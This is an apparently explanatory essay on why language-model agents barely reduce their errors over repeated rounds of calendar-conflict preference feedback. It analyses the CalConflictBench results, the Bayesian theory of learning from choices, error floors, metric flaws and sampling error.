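# Why language-model agents fail to improve their decisions across repeated rounds of preference feedback

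## The repeated-choice problem and what learning would look like

Preference learning means working out what a person wants from their choices, corrections and reactions. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions on someone's behalf. When an agent repeatedly makes the same kind of decision for the same person, it gets new evidence of their preferences each time, so its fiftieth decision should be better than its first. Yet Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, found almost no such improvement when they tested off-the-shelf language models on CalConflictBench, a benchmark of simulated calendar decisions.

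That benchmark uses an everyday task in which several meetings fall in the same slot and the assistant has to accept one and decline the rest. In an example from Li and colleagues, a doctoral student has five conflicting events on a January afternoon: a planning meeting, an equipment calibration, work on a data script, the lab's reading group and a résumé workshop. The student goes to the calibration. The assistant has an organization chart, the calendar so far and a record of what the student did in earlier clashes, but no list of the student's priorities. It soon has to handle another clash.

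People can already buy agents for this sort of work. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened its Dots, which can send email and make purchases for their owner, to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026. More than 10 million people had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, by late October, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that the agent learns from conversations, "getting sharper along the way".

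### Rounds, feedback and memory

A round is one decision by the agent, followed by feedback on what the user would have chosen. A trajectory is the sequence of rounds with one user. The error rate is the share of rounds in which the agent's choice differs from the user's. If the agent is learning, this rate should fall over the trajectory.

Feedback can be full or partial. Full feedback reveals the user's preferred option every round, whatever the agent picked. Partial feedback covers only the options the agent tried or asked about. It includes what the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls bandit feedback, in which the learner sees only the result of its own pick. With partial feedback, a learner cannot directly assess an option it never tries, so it must sometimes give up its best-known choice to find out about another. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*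 (2026) describes this as a tension between exploration and exploitation. Full feedback removes that tension. CalConflictBench gives full feedback, which makes it the easier case, so a model's failure to improve there cannot be explained by a lack of access to the right answer.

A language model can use evidence about a user without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. In this process, called in-context learning, the model adapts to past rounds included in its prompt, the text it reads before answering. The history window, W, is the number of past rounds in the prompt. An agent may also have an external memory, a store outside the prompt that it can read and rewrite between rounds. Li and colleagues built one that holds at most ten short statements of strategy, and OpenAI gives ChatGPT users a summary of remembered facts that they can inspect and correct.

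*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning as adjusting the model's weights after each example so that the correct prediction becomes more likely. Developers typically do this before release, with examples from many users, whereas learning within a trajectory happens afterwards and concerns one person. The two are easy to confuse in a table of results, because a model that picked up good general sense about office work in training may start with a low error rate and still learn nothing about its current user. The right training can also make a model better at in-context learning.

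### A model of the user

To say how fast a learner should improve, one needs some account of how the user chooses. The usual one in economics is the multinomial logit model, which Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, apply to agents that decide for a user. Each option has a list of attributes, x₁ to xₖ. For a meeting these might be whether it has a deadline today, whether the boss is coming, and how long it lasts. The user attaches a preference weight β to each attribute (these weights describe the person and have nothing to do with the weights inside the language model). The utility of option j, meaning how much the user values it, is then a weighted sum plus a random term:

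U(j) = β₁x₁(j) + β₂x₂(j) + … + βₖxₖ(j) + ε(j)

The term ε(j) stands for everything that moves the user and that the attributes leave out. The user picks the option with the highest utility. Write V(j) for the weighted sum without ε(j). If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability that the user picks option j out of J options is

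P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(J))]

Suppose a user gives weight 2 to a deadline and weight 1 to the boss's presence, and three meetings clash: one with a deadline, one with the boss, and one with neither. Their V values are 2, 1 and 0, and the formula gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling both weights raises the deadline meeting's probability to 0.87. The ratio of the weights therefore reflects what the user cares about, and their overall size reflects how reliably the user acts on it.

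The agent does not know β. Before the first round it has only a prior, a probability for each possible β. After T choices, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(β | choices 1 to T) ∝ P(choice 1 | β) × … × P(choice T | β) × P(β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the cold start, when there are no choices yet, the posterior equals the prior. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) writes the same rule as a chain, in which the posterior after one round is the prior for the next. So as long as the user's preferences stay fixed, a learner with an accurate current posterior can discard the transcript without losing any information about those preferences.

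The ideal learner is a program that performs this calculation exactly and then picks the option the user is most likely to choose. Qiu and colleagues built one for a flight recommendation task and used it as an upper bound on what language models could achieve. The bound holds because a Bayesian predictor adapts faster, on average, than any other method to tasks drawn from the distribution it assumes, as *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains. It can fail when users don't fit that assumption. Qiu and colleagues' learner assumed that users were consistent, since it scored each possible set of preferences by whether it was compatible with the user's choice. Real people were not consistent, and when they replaced the simulated users, language models trained on the learner's recommendations outperformed it.

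### Four types of user

A small example shows the shape that learning should have. Let users come in four equally common types, A, B, C and D. Each round offers five events. Every type has one favourite among the five, and two types may share a favourite. The user picks their type's favourite with probability 0.8 and each of the other four events with probability 0.05. (In the logit formula, this means that the favourite's V exceeds the others' by about 2.8, the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.05 = 16.)

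In round 1, types A and B share a favourite, while C and D each have their own. The user picks the event that A and B favour. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for A and for B, and 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 for C and for D. Dividing by their total, 0.425, gives posteriors of about 0.47 each for A and B and 0.03 each for C and D.

In round 2, A and D share a favourite, and B and C have their own. A learner that considered only the most likely type would have to choose at random between A and B. The ideal learner averages over all four types, and D's probability of 0.03 is enough to make it choose the event that A and D share, which has a 42.5% chance of being the user's choice, against 40.3% for B's favourite. The user picks that event, and the posteriors move to about 0.89 for A, 0.06 for B, 0.003 for C and 0.06 for D.

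The table extends the posteriors to a third choice, which fits only A. Its last column gives the ideal learner's chance of error in the next round. To make the rows comparable, we assume that each type has a different favourite among the options in that round.

| Choices seen so far | A | B | C | D | Chance of error next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 76% |
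| One (fits A and B) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Two (second fits A and D) | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 29% |
| Three (third fits A alone) | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 21% |
| Very many, from a user of type A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Nearly all the improvement comes in the first three rounds. Real preferences have more dimensions than four types can capture and would take longer to learn, but a steep fall followed by a plateau should still appear.

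Each choice that fits a type multiplies its score by 16 relative to a type that the choice does not fit, so after two rounds the relative scores are 256 for A, 16 for B and D, and 1 for C. Only the number of fits counts, so the order of the rounds makes no difference. A real learner can therefore be tested by reordering the rounds, and language models do not fully pass this test. *Everything Is Prediction* sets out the theoretical case that a model reading examples in its prompt performs something close to Bayesian inference, but adds that the predictions of actual models shift with the order of the examples.

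The shortcut also shows how uneven a single trajectory can be. If the third choice had fitted B alone, A and B would have had two fits each and tied at 0.48, so one stray choice would have erased A's lead. The ideal learner recovers as more choices come in, but its error curve looks smooth only when averaged over many users.

### The error floor

The last row of the table is the error floor. At that point the learner fully knows the user's type, but it still gets one round in five wrong because the user departs from their own favourite one time in five. More feedback cannot reduce this error. A flat error curve can therefore mean that the learner has learned nothing or that it has learned all it can, depending on the error level. In this example, those levels are 76% and 20% respectively.

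Predictions of real people's choices have an error floor too. *Experience and rationality under risk* reports that subjects who faced one of their earlier choices a second time gave the same answer in 70.8% of cases. *Ambiguity preferences for health* reports 76%. If a person answers a two-way question twice, independently and with the same probabilities, 70.8% agreement roughly corresponds to choosing the favoured option 82% of the time, and even a perfect predictor would miss the other 18%. For 76% agreement, the floor is about 14%. Both experiments repeated questions on which the subjects were close to indifferent, so these floors are probably high for everyday decisions. Someone who has to choose between a thesis defence and a résumé workshop will choose the same way almost every time. In the logit formula, too, the floor for a round is higher when the V values of the best options are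 closer.

Recommender-system researchers encountered the same limit years ago and called it the "magic barrier". *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) tries to quantify it for standard accuracy measures. Qiu and colleagues encountered it too when they recruited 500 people to choose flights. Every model they tested, including the ideal learner, predicted these people's choices much less accurately than those of simulated users. The researchers attributed the gap to choices that did not match the participants' own stated preferences.

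The height of the floor also depends on what the agent can see. Li and colleagues list fatigue, stress and mood among the things that drive real calendar decisions but don't appear in calendar data. If a user skips a meeting because they are tired, the decision looks like noise to an agent that sees only the calendar, but an agent that had read "I slept badly" in a message that morning might have predicted it.

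### Where learning can break down

Several steps separate a user's choice from the agent's next decision, and a fault at any of them can keep the error rate well above the floor. The four-type example shows roughly how much each fault raises the error rate when the user is of type A.

1. Starting assumptions. A learner that begins 97% sure of type C, with 1% on each of the others, still has A in front after the same two choices, at 0.66. A bad prior of this kind delays learning without preventing it. But a learner whose list of possible types leaves out A will never find it, however many rounds go by.

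2. Updating. The learner may draw too little from each choice. If it treats a choice as only twice as likely under a type that favours it, when the true ratio is 16, it reaches 0.44 for A after two rounds where it should have reached 0.89. It can also draw too much, for instance by settling on B for good after round 1.

3. Retention. A learner with a history window of one round has forgotten round 1 by the time it has seen round 2. It holds A and D at 0.47 each, with no trace of the evidence against D. A poor summary in an external memory does the same damage.

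4. Use in the decision. A learner can have the right posterior and still accept whichever meeting has the most senior attendee. Tsvilodub and colleagues separate the belief about the user, the policy that turns this belief into probabilities for the options, and the final action, and they test language models at each layer, since a model may get the belief right and lose it on the way to the recommendation.

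5. Quality of feedback. Suppose the user is of type C this time, and the agent proposes the event that A and B favour in round 1. If the user picks C's favourite and the agent sees it, C rises to 0.84. If the agent hears only "not that one", C and D sit at 0.41 each, and it cannot tell them apart. And if the user says "fine" out of politeness, a learner that takes the answer at face value puts 0.47 on each of the two types that A and B represent, and only 0.03 on the right one.

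## The calendar experiment and its results

CalConflictBench simulates a year of meetings for each user and measures how often a language model accepts the event the user would have chosen. Li and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Eightfold.ai released the benchmark in January 2026 and published it that July in the proceedings of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. The July abstract repeats the main figures from January, including an average error rate of 35% for one of the best models.

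### Building the simulated users

The benchmark needed realistic office calendars with a known right answer. Li and colleagues interviewed people in the jobs they wanted to simulate, including heads of research labs, PhD students, executives and engineers. They also studied organization charts and anonymized real calendars. They then used this material to write a schema, or template, for each role.

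A schema lists the role's regular meetings, with their usual topics, frequency, length and attendees. It also contains a few explicit rules, called priority principles, for settling scheduling conflicts. These may put leadership duties first for one role and give more weight to deadlines for another. Finally, the schema lists the usual reasons why someone in that role would decline or postpone a meeting, such as travel or an urgent task.

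A program then creates an organization, gives every person in it a role with matching principles, and fills 52 weeks with regular events that do not overlap. The principles stay the same all year. The agent never sees them, but it does see the user's role. Since the principles come with the role, a model that knows what lab heads or engineers usually care about starts with a useful guess about the user's principles.

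The program creates the clashes last. It picks a regular event and marks it as accepted or declined, at a preset ratio. For an accepted event, it adds competing events that the user declines. For a declined event, it adds one competitor that a principle strongly favours, along with others that the user also declines. It edits event details to give the user a reason for the choice, for example by inserting "milestone due 5pm", adding a senior attendee, or requiring attendance in person. Some clashes depend on one such detail, while in harder ones the user has to balance urgency against relationships or values.

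Three annotators from a crowdsourcing platform reviewed each clash, two working independently and the third settling their disagreements. They checked, for instance, that the attendees fitted the organization chart, that the events posed a real trade-off, and that the principles justified the accepted event. They could edit details, change which event counted as accepted, or reject the clash.

The "user's choice" in this benchmark is therefore an answer that follows from written rules and that reviewers found convincing, not a choice made by a real person. These users never depart from their principles, whereas the users in the four-type example did so one time in five. The error floor should therefore be low. A small model that Li and colleagues trained specially for the task had an average error rate of 0.12, which confirms this.

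### One clash in detail

The doctoral student who goes to the equipment calibration is called James Carter, and he belongs to a fictional laboratory of 18 people. These are his five events, in the order in which the reference answer ranks them:

| Event | Time | Who else attends | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment calibration | 14:32–14:40 | One postdoctoral researcher | 1 (accepted) |
| Work on a data script | 14:35–14:42 | Both postdoctoral researchers | 2 |
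| Planning meeting | 14:30–14:45 | The head of the lab and both postdoctoral researchers | 3 |
| Reading group | 14:38–14:44 | The head of the lab | 4 |
| Résumé workshop | 14:30–14:33 | A fellow PhD student | 5 |

(The times are a little odd. The workshop ends before the script session begins, so Carter could have attended both.)

The agent also gets the lab's mission, a list of Carter's duties, the organization chart and his calendar so far, which includes one earlier clash. Two days before, Carter went to a planning session for his qualifying exam instead of the weekly lab meeting, a brainstorming session, a reading discussion and a check-in on coursework and professional development.

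Carter has just skipped the weekly lab meeting for something tied to a milestone, which suggests that he does not choose by seniority or routine. Without that earlier clash, an assistant might well send him to the planning meeting, because his supervisor and both postdoctoral researchers will be there. The reference answer is to choose the calibration, for similar reasons. Missing it could spoil upcoming experiments, whereas a written update can replace the planning meeting, and Carter's past choices favoured milestones over routine meetings and open-ended discussion.

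However, a single past choice can fit more than one rule. Carter's first choice fits both "milestones before routine" and "my own degree before the group's business", and the second rule might favor the data script over the calibration. After the second clash, the agent can see that Carter chose the calibration, which makes the milestones rule more likely. An agent that learns from feedback has to make many small inferences like this over the year.

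### The protocol: 104 separate prompts

Li and colleagues tested each model on ten users from two organizations. Each user's trajectory has 104 decisions, for a total of 1,040 per model. (They describe this as sampling one decision a week, but 104 decisions in 52 weeks is two a week.) In the main test, every clash has five events (M = 5), and the prompt shows up to 20 past rounds (W = 20).

In each round t, the agent sets a value a for each event i, with a = 1 to accept and a = 0 to decline, and it must accept exactly one event. It must also rank all the events by priority and briefly explain its choice. It answers in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.

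Every decision is a separate prompt, and the model retains nothing from one to the next. Feedback reaches it only through the history section, which lists past clashes and what the user decided. This section leaves out the model's own earlier answers, so it never directly shows the model's mistakes. The model can learn only in context, from the listed examples. The list is empty at the first decision and grows by one each round until it holds 20, after which each new example replaces the oldest. An ideal learner restricted to this window would therefore make most of its progress early, and from the 21st decision on it would always have the same number of examples.

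The wording of the prompt matters too. Li and colleagues instruct the model to consider six things: the "principles and reasoning" given for each event, the organizational hierarchy, urgency and importance, patterns in similar past decisions, the effect on stakeholders and organizational goals, and scheduling constraints. The first item is puzzling, because the principles are supposed to be hidden and the printed example contains none. Only one of the six items concerns past decisions, and the prompt includes no instruction to work out what this particular user cares about. A model can therefore put hierarchy or urgency ahead of the user's past decisions and still be following its instructions.

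### Three measures

Li and colleagues average the error rate over the first N rounds:

E(N) = (wrong choices in rounds 1 to N) / N

With five events, a model that picks at random has an expected error rate of 0.80. An invalid answer, such as one the scoring program cannot read, counts as an error.

The average is cumulative, so the figure for N = 50 covers rounds 1 to 50 and includes the early mistakes. If a model improves late in the year, its average will fall only modestly.

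The second measure, Optimal Rank Distance (ORD), gives partial credit for a near miss. Let pos be the number of events that the model ranked above the user's choice. Then

ORD = 1 − pos / (M − 1)

A higher score is better, despite the word "distance". If an agent had ranked Carter's planning meeting first and the calibration second, pos would be 1 and the score would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, although the decision would count as an error. A model that always ranked the user's choice first would score 1, one that always ranked it last would score 0, and random rankings would average 0.5.

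The Error Reduction Rate is the measure that bears directly on learning. It compares the error rate in the first quarter of the trajectory with that in the last:

Error Reduction Rate = (E_first − E_last) / E_first

Each quarter has 26 decisions. A model that makes 13 mistakes in the first quarter and 5 in the last has a rate of (13 − 5)/13 = 0.62. A rate of zero means no change, and a negative rate means the model got worse. Because the formula averages over whole quarters, it largely misses learning completed within the first few decisions.

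### How the models performed

The models in the main test date from 2024 and 2025. They include open models from Alibaba (Qwen3), Meta (Llama) and the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo), as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "8B" in a name such as Qwen3-8B means that the model has about 8 billion weights. "Think" marks reasoning versions, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

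| Model or method | Error, round 1 | Error, rounds 1–25 | Error, rounds 1–104 | ORD, rounds 1–104 | Error Reduction Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.76 | −0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.75 | −0.039 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.161 |
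| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.027 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.004 |
| OLMo3-32B-Think | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.088 |
| ReAct | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.007 |
| ReAct with memory | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.79 | −0.162 |

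In the first round, with no history, every model except Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo3-7B got between 56% and 70% of the decisions right, compared with 20% for guessing. The models could rely only on the description of the user's role and general assumptions about offices.

The models barely improved after the early rounds. GPT-5's error rate was 0.42 in the first round and averaged 0.35 over the year, but part of that drop came early, since its average was already 0.39 over the first 25 rounds. Its Error Reduction Rate of 0.092 means that its error rate fell from 0.39 to about 0.35 in the last quarter, or roughly one fewer mistake in 26 decisions. Qwen3-30B-Think had the highest reduction rate, 0.161, which amounts to one or two fewer mistakes per quarter. The ordinary Qwen3-30B had a rate of only 0.069, so writing out intermediate steps may have helped a little.

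The cumulative averages imply error rates for separate stretches of the year. GPT-5 averaged 0.39 over the first 25 rounds and 0.36 over the first 50, so its error rate in rounds 26 to 50 was (50 × 0.36 − 25 × 0.39)/25 = 0.33. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for rounds 51 to 75 and 0.32 for the rest. Qwen3-30B-Think's error rates over the same four stretches were about 0.38, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.32. The published averages have only two decimals, so the later figures could be off by 0.03, but neither model's error rate declines steadily or falls steeply and then levels off.

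Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate rose from 0.30 in the first round to an average of 0.38 over the year, yet its Error Reduction Rate is 0.088, which indicates improvement. The two results differ because the Error Reduction Rate compares the last quarter with the whole first quarter, when the model's error rate was about 0.40. The low first-round figure has almost no influence on it.

That first-round figure deserves little weight anyway, because it is based on the opening clashes of only ten users. In eleven of the thirteen rows, the average error over rounds 1 to 25 is higher than the error in round 1. The history may have distracted the models, but they also all faced the same opening clashes. If those happened to be easy, every model would have had a lower error in round 1 than afterwards.

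Model size made less difference than one might expect. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.37 over the year, better than the 14-billion version and only two points behind GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 0.83 on the ranking measure both in the first round and over the whole year. If it always accepted its top-ranked event, this score and its error rate imply that it ranked the user's choice about third of five, on average, in the rounds it got wrong. That is only slightly better than putting the other four events in random order, which would have placed the user's choice halfway between third and fourth on average.

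Li and colleagues conclude that current models lack a "preference-evolving" capability, meaning the ability to infer a user's decision principles over time. The table supports the core of this claim, as no model made substantially fewer mistakes at the end of the year than at the beginning. Two of their other statements are stronger than the data support. They describe the reduction rates as near zero or negative, which fits most rows but understates the 0.161 of Qwen3-30B-Think and the 0.122 of GPT-5-nano. They also write that agents degrade as the horizon grows, but this is true of most models only if round 1 is the starting point. Only ReAct with memory had a worse average for the year than for rounds 1 to 25.

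### What "memory" meant in the ReAct test

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a prompting method in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as looking something up. ReAct with memory had the worst reduction rate in the table, at −0.162, even though an agent that works this way could plausibly learn more than a model that answers straight away. The error rate for ReAct with memory rose by about six points between the first and last quarters.

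ReAct with memory was a much weaker test of memory than its name suggests. Since every decision was a single prompt with a single reply, Li and colleagues implemented both methods as output formats. For ReAct, the model had to write a block of reasoning and then a block with its answer. For ReAct with memory, it first had to copy out the past rounds from the prompt, and then reason and answer. The model had no external memory and carried no notes from one decision to the next. The result is evidence that restating the history does not help a model use it, but it does not apply to agents that maintain their own record of the user.

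### The model that was almost always wrong

OLMo3-7B has an error rate of 0.98 in the first round and 1.00 in every later round. Bad judgement cannot plausibly explain this, because a model that ignored the calendar and guessed would be right one time in five. It also cannot plausibly explain the model's ranking score of 0.00. To get that score with valid rankings, the model would have had to put the user's choice last in practically every clash, which would require knowing the user's preferences extremely well.

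Invalid output is by far the more likely cause. Li and colleagues count invalid answers as errors, and an answer without a usable ranking would presumably score zero on ORD. They do not report how many of OLMo3-7B's answers were invalid, but the scores imply that nearly all were. The larger OLMo3-32B-Think, from the same family, scored in the normal range.

Other researchers have seen format problems of this size. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), the original parser could read Llama-3.1-8B's answers in only 3 of 20 runs. In the other 17, the model had wrapped its JSON in extra formatting, answered in prose, or hit the length limit before finishing. After the researchers improved the parser, it could read all 20.

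An answer that fails to parse can also contain a good decision. On one task in *EHR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in recruitment, the model MiniMax-M3 produced valid JSON in only 298 of 872 responses. A simpler text search found a clear verdict in all 872, and 70% of those verdicts matched the reference answer.

The OLMo3-7B row therefore reflects how well the model followed an output format rather than whether it learned preferences, so its reduction rate of −0.004 is not meaningful. The model is best left out of any count of those that failed to improve.

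Format trouble may also have inflated the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 0.65, but it cannot account for all of the errors if invalid answers score zero on ORD, the ranking score. The model's average ORD of 0.62 would then mean that at most 38% of its answers were invalid, so at least 27 of the 65 percentage points of error would come from readable answers that named the wrong event.

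### More events per clash

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with two to five clashing events, and its average error rate rose with each added event. Some increase is expected, because a random guess is wrong 50% of the time with two events, 67% with three, 75% with four and 80% with five.

The same increase appeared when they tested single decisions without any history. They infer that the errors come mainly from the difficulty of judging one clash, rather than from the length of the trajectory. That inference is reasonable, and it affects how to read the main results, which all use five events. A model may have learned that a user puts deadlines first, but its error rate would stay high if it couldn't identify which of the five events had the most pressing deadline.

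They also say that such errors accumulate and compound from round to round. The errors do add up, but it is hard to see how they could compound in this experiment. The history in each prompt shows the user's own decisions, so a wrong answer in round 10 doesn't change what the model reads in round 11.

### A longer history window

Varying the history window is the most direct test of whether a model uses its feedback. With W = 1, the model cannot build up knowledge of the user, so its Error Reduction Rate should be close to zero. With W = 20, the model has few examples early in the first quarter and a full set throughout the last quarter. If it learns from them, its rate should be clearly positive, and the rates for W = 5 and W = 10 should fall in between.

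Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern. Li and colleagues tested it with windows of 1, 5, 10 and 20 rounds and found small, inconsistent changes in the reduction rate. In some settings a longer window made the result worse. They conclude that extra context alone is not enough for a model to adapt to a user.

This is good evidence for Qwen3-8B, because the longer prompts contained up to 20 times as many examples of the user's choices and the model made no visible use of them. It is less certain that the result holds for stronger models. Qwen3-8B had a reduction rate of just 0.026 in the main test, and if a model hardly learns from 20 examples, showing it only one should make little difference. Testing GPT-5 or Qwen3-30B-Think would have been more informative. Comparing the average error rate at each window size would also have helped, since a model could benefit from 20 examples throughout most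 of the year without improving much between the first quarter and the last.

Li and colleagues stopped at 20 past rounds because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. By the end of the year, more than 80 of the user's earlier decisions were therefore no longer available to a model in their main test.

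## How much the flat error rates show

Li and colleagues conclude from the flat error rates that current language models cannot infer a user's principles over time. The published results don't show how much the error rates could have varied by chance or how well a good learner would have scored on the same clashes, and readers need both to judge that conclusion.

### Sampling error

Each quarter of the year has 26 decisions for each of ten users, or 260 in all. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so the ones that follow are rough estimates from their published averages. If the decisions are independent and the error rate p is 0.38, the standard error of one quarter's rate, meaning the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one, is

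√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.38 × 0.62/260) = 0.030

The Error Reduction Rate equals 1 − E_last/E_first, so noise from both quarters enters it. For a model that does not improve, its standard error is about

√2 × 0.030/0.38 = 0.11

A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of an estimate. GPT-5's reduction rate is 0.092, with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.30, so it may have got slightly worse over the year or cut its errors by nearly a third. No model's rate is more than two standard errors from zero, not even that of ReAct with memory, where −0.162 looked like a clear decline.

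The highest rate, Qwen3-30B-Think's 0.161, is also about what luck would produce. If twelve independent models learned nothing, the best of them would score 0.18 on average. Its lead over the ordinary Qwen3-30B is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps. Evaluators often overlook that the top score in a long table may be due to luck. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for model evaluations, re-analyzed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends the same kind of correction, as well as pairing the models' answers to the same question.

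Assuming independence is generous, because all of one user's decisions follow from the same principles and ten users from two organizations are a small sample. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An error of that size here would raise 0.11 to between 0.18 and 0.28. However, the reduction rate compares each user's last quarter with the same user's first, so constant differences between users largely cancel out. The margin depends on how much the change varied from user to user, which can't be determined without per-user results.

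The definition of the reduction rate biases it slightly downward. Li and colleagues define the rate for a single trajectory and average their results over ten trajectories. Dividing by a noisy first-quarter error rate makes the ratio E_last/E_first too large on average. With 26 decisions per quarter, a model that learned nothing would have an expected rate of about −0.08 instead of 0.

The number of decisions is also unclear in two ways. If Li and colleagues did sample one decision a week, and the total of 104 is wrong, the standard error would be 0.16. In the first-round column, ten users with one decision each could produce only multiples of 0.1, but the published values are all multiples of 0.02, including 0.44 and 0.98. That would fit 50 answers, perhaps five attempts at each of ten opening clashes. The standard error of a first-round figure would then lie between 0.07, if the 50 answers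 were independent, and 0.15, if a model always repeated its answer to the same clash. If the researchers ran the whole year five times, the standard error of the reduction rate could be as low as 0.05, in which case the highest and lowest rates in the table would be distinguishable from zero.

### Fast learning leaves little trace

The Error Reduction Rate can understate improvement that happens early, and more data would not fix this. Suppose a learner's error rate falls in equal steps from 0.45 to 0.15 over the first five rounds and then stays there. It makes an expected 1.5 errors in those five rounds and 21 × 0.15 = 3.15 in the other 21 rounds of the quarter. Its average error rate is therefore 4.65/26 = 0.179, and its reduction rate is only (0.179 − 0.15)/0.179 = 0.16. The table compares this learner with two other invented ones.

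| Hypothetical learner | Error, first quarter | Error, last quarter | Error Reduction Rate | Error, whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.45 to 0.15 in five rounds, then stays flat | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Falls evenly from 0.45 to 0.15 over the year | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Falls evenly from 0.45 to 0.35 over the year | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The learner in the middle row makes almost twice as many mistakes as the fast learner, yet its reduction rate is more than three times as high. The fast learner and the learner in the bottom row have nearly the same reduction rate, although the fast learner is right 84% of the time and the bottom-row learner only 60%. Even the ideal learner in the four-type example would have a reduction rate of 0.17 if it followed the path in that table over 104 rounds. A low reduction rate is therefore a bad sign only when the error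 level is also high.

The published averages are cumulative, so they understate late learning. If the error rate fell from 0.38 to 0.28 after round 75, the published average would fall only from 0.38 to 0.35.

### Twelve examples against twenty

The prompt never shows more than 20 past decisions, so even an ideal learner would level off early. In the first quarter, the prompt already shows 12 on average. Although the Error Reduction Rate compares the start of the year with the end, the model's examples increase only from an average of 12 to 20, a much smaller difference than the time span suggests.

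For the shorter windows that Li and colleagues tried with Qwen3-8B, the difference between the first and last quarters almost disappears. The window holds an average of 7.9 examples in the first quarter and 10 in the last when W = 10, and 4.4 and 5 when W = 5. Even a good learner would have had a low reduction rate in these settings, so the rates are weak evidence about whether Qwen3-8B was using its history.

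### How much there was to learn

The users' principles are tied to their roles, so a model can get many decisions right before it sees any feedback, which leaves less for it to learn from the feedback. Some of the ten users may share a role, since a laboratory has several PhD students.

The program that generates the clashes also introduces chance. It first marks a regular event as accepted or declined at the preset ratio, then randomly draws one of the role's principles, favoring those with more weight, and builds the competing events around it. The same weekly meeting can therefore be accepted in March and declined in April, and the outcome sometimes depends on a minor principle. The event details usually include a clue, such as an inserted deadline, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often someone who knew all of a user's principles and their weights would still pick the wrong event.

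They did not calculate an ideal learner's score either. Tsvilodub and colleagues had one for their flight recommendations, because the set of possible preferences was small and known. Without such a score, GPT-5's average error of 0.35 is hard to interpret. If the best possible error after 20 examples is 0.10, GPT-5 did badly, but if it is 0.30, GPT-5 was close to the limit.

Running the whole year with no history would have been an easy and useful control, because the clashes in the last quarter are different from those in the first and may be harder. A difference of four percentage points in difficulty would be enough to hide a reduction rate of 0.1.

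### Why the finding still has force

The error levels help resolve several of these doubts. From round 26 on, GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-Think both had an error rate of about 0.34, although every prompt by then contained 20 of the user's decisions. The fast learner in the table would have been at 0.15. So these models did not learn the user's preferences quickly and then level off at a low error rate.

The untrained models' error rates are unlikely to have levelled off near the lowest achievable error, because the specially trained model averaged 0.12 on the same evaluation data. Most of the untrained models' mistakes were therefore avoidable in principle.

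However, the trained model's low average error could have come from what it learned in training. Li and colleagues pooled the calendars of 40 users from four organizations and split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, so the model had probably seen many users with the same roles as the test users. It could also have learned patterns in the generating program's output, such as which kinds of detail the program adds to the event meant to win. Some of the test users may not even have been new to the model, since 20% of 40 calendars is eight and the test had ten users. Knowledge of roles would not by itself explain why the model's error also fell by about three quarters within each trajectory, so it probably did learn from the users' decisions as well.

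Part of the finding also holds despite the sampling error. Even for Qwen3-30B-Think, the upper end of the confidence interval for the reduction rate is about 0.36, so probably none of the untrained models halved its error rate between the first quarter and the last. They made many avoidable mistakes all year and improved modestly at most, but 260 decisions per quarter are too few to establish whether they improved at all.

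### Newer models

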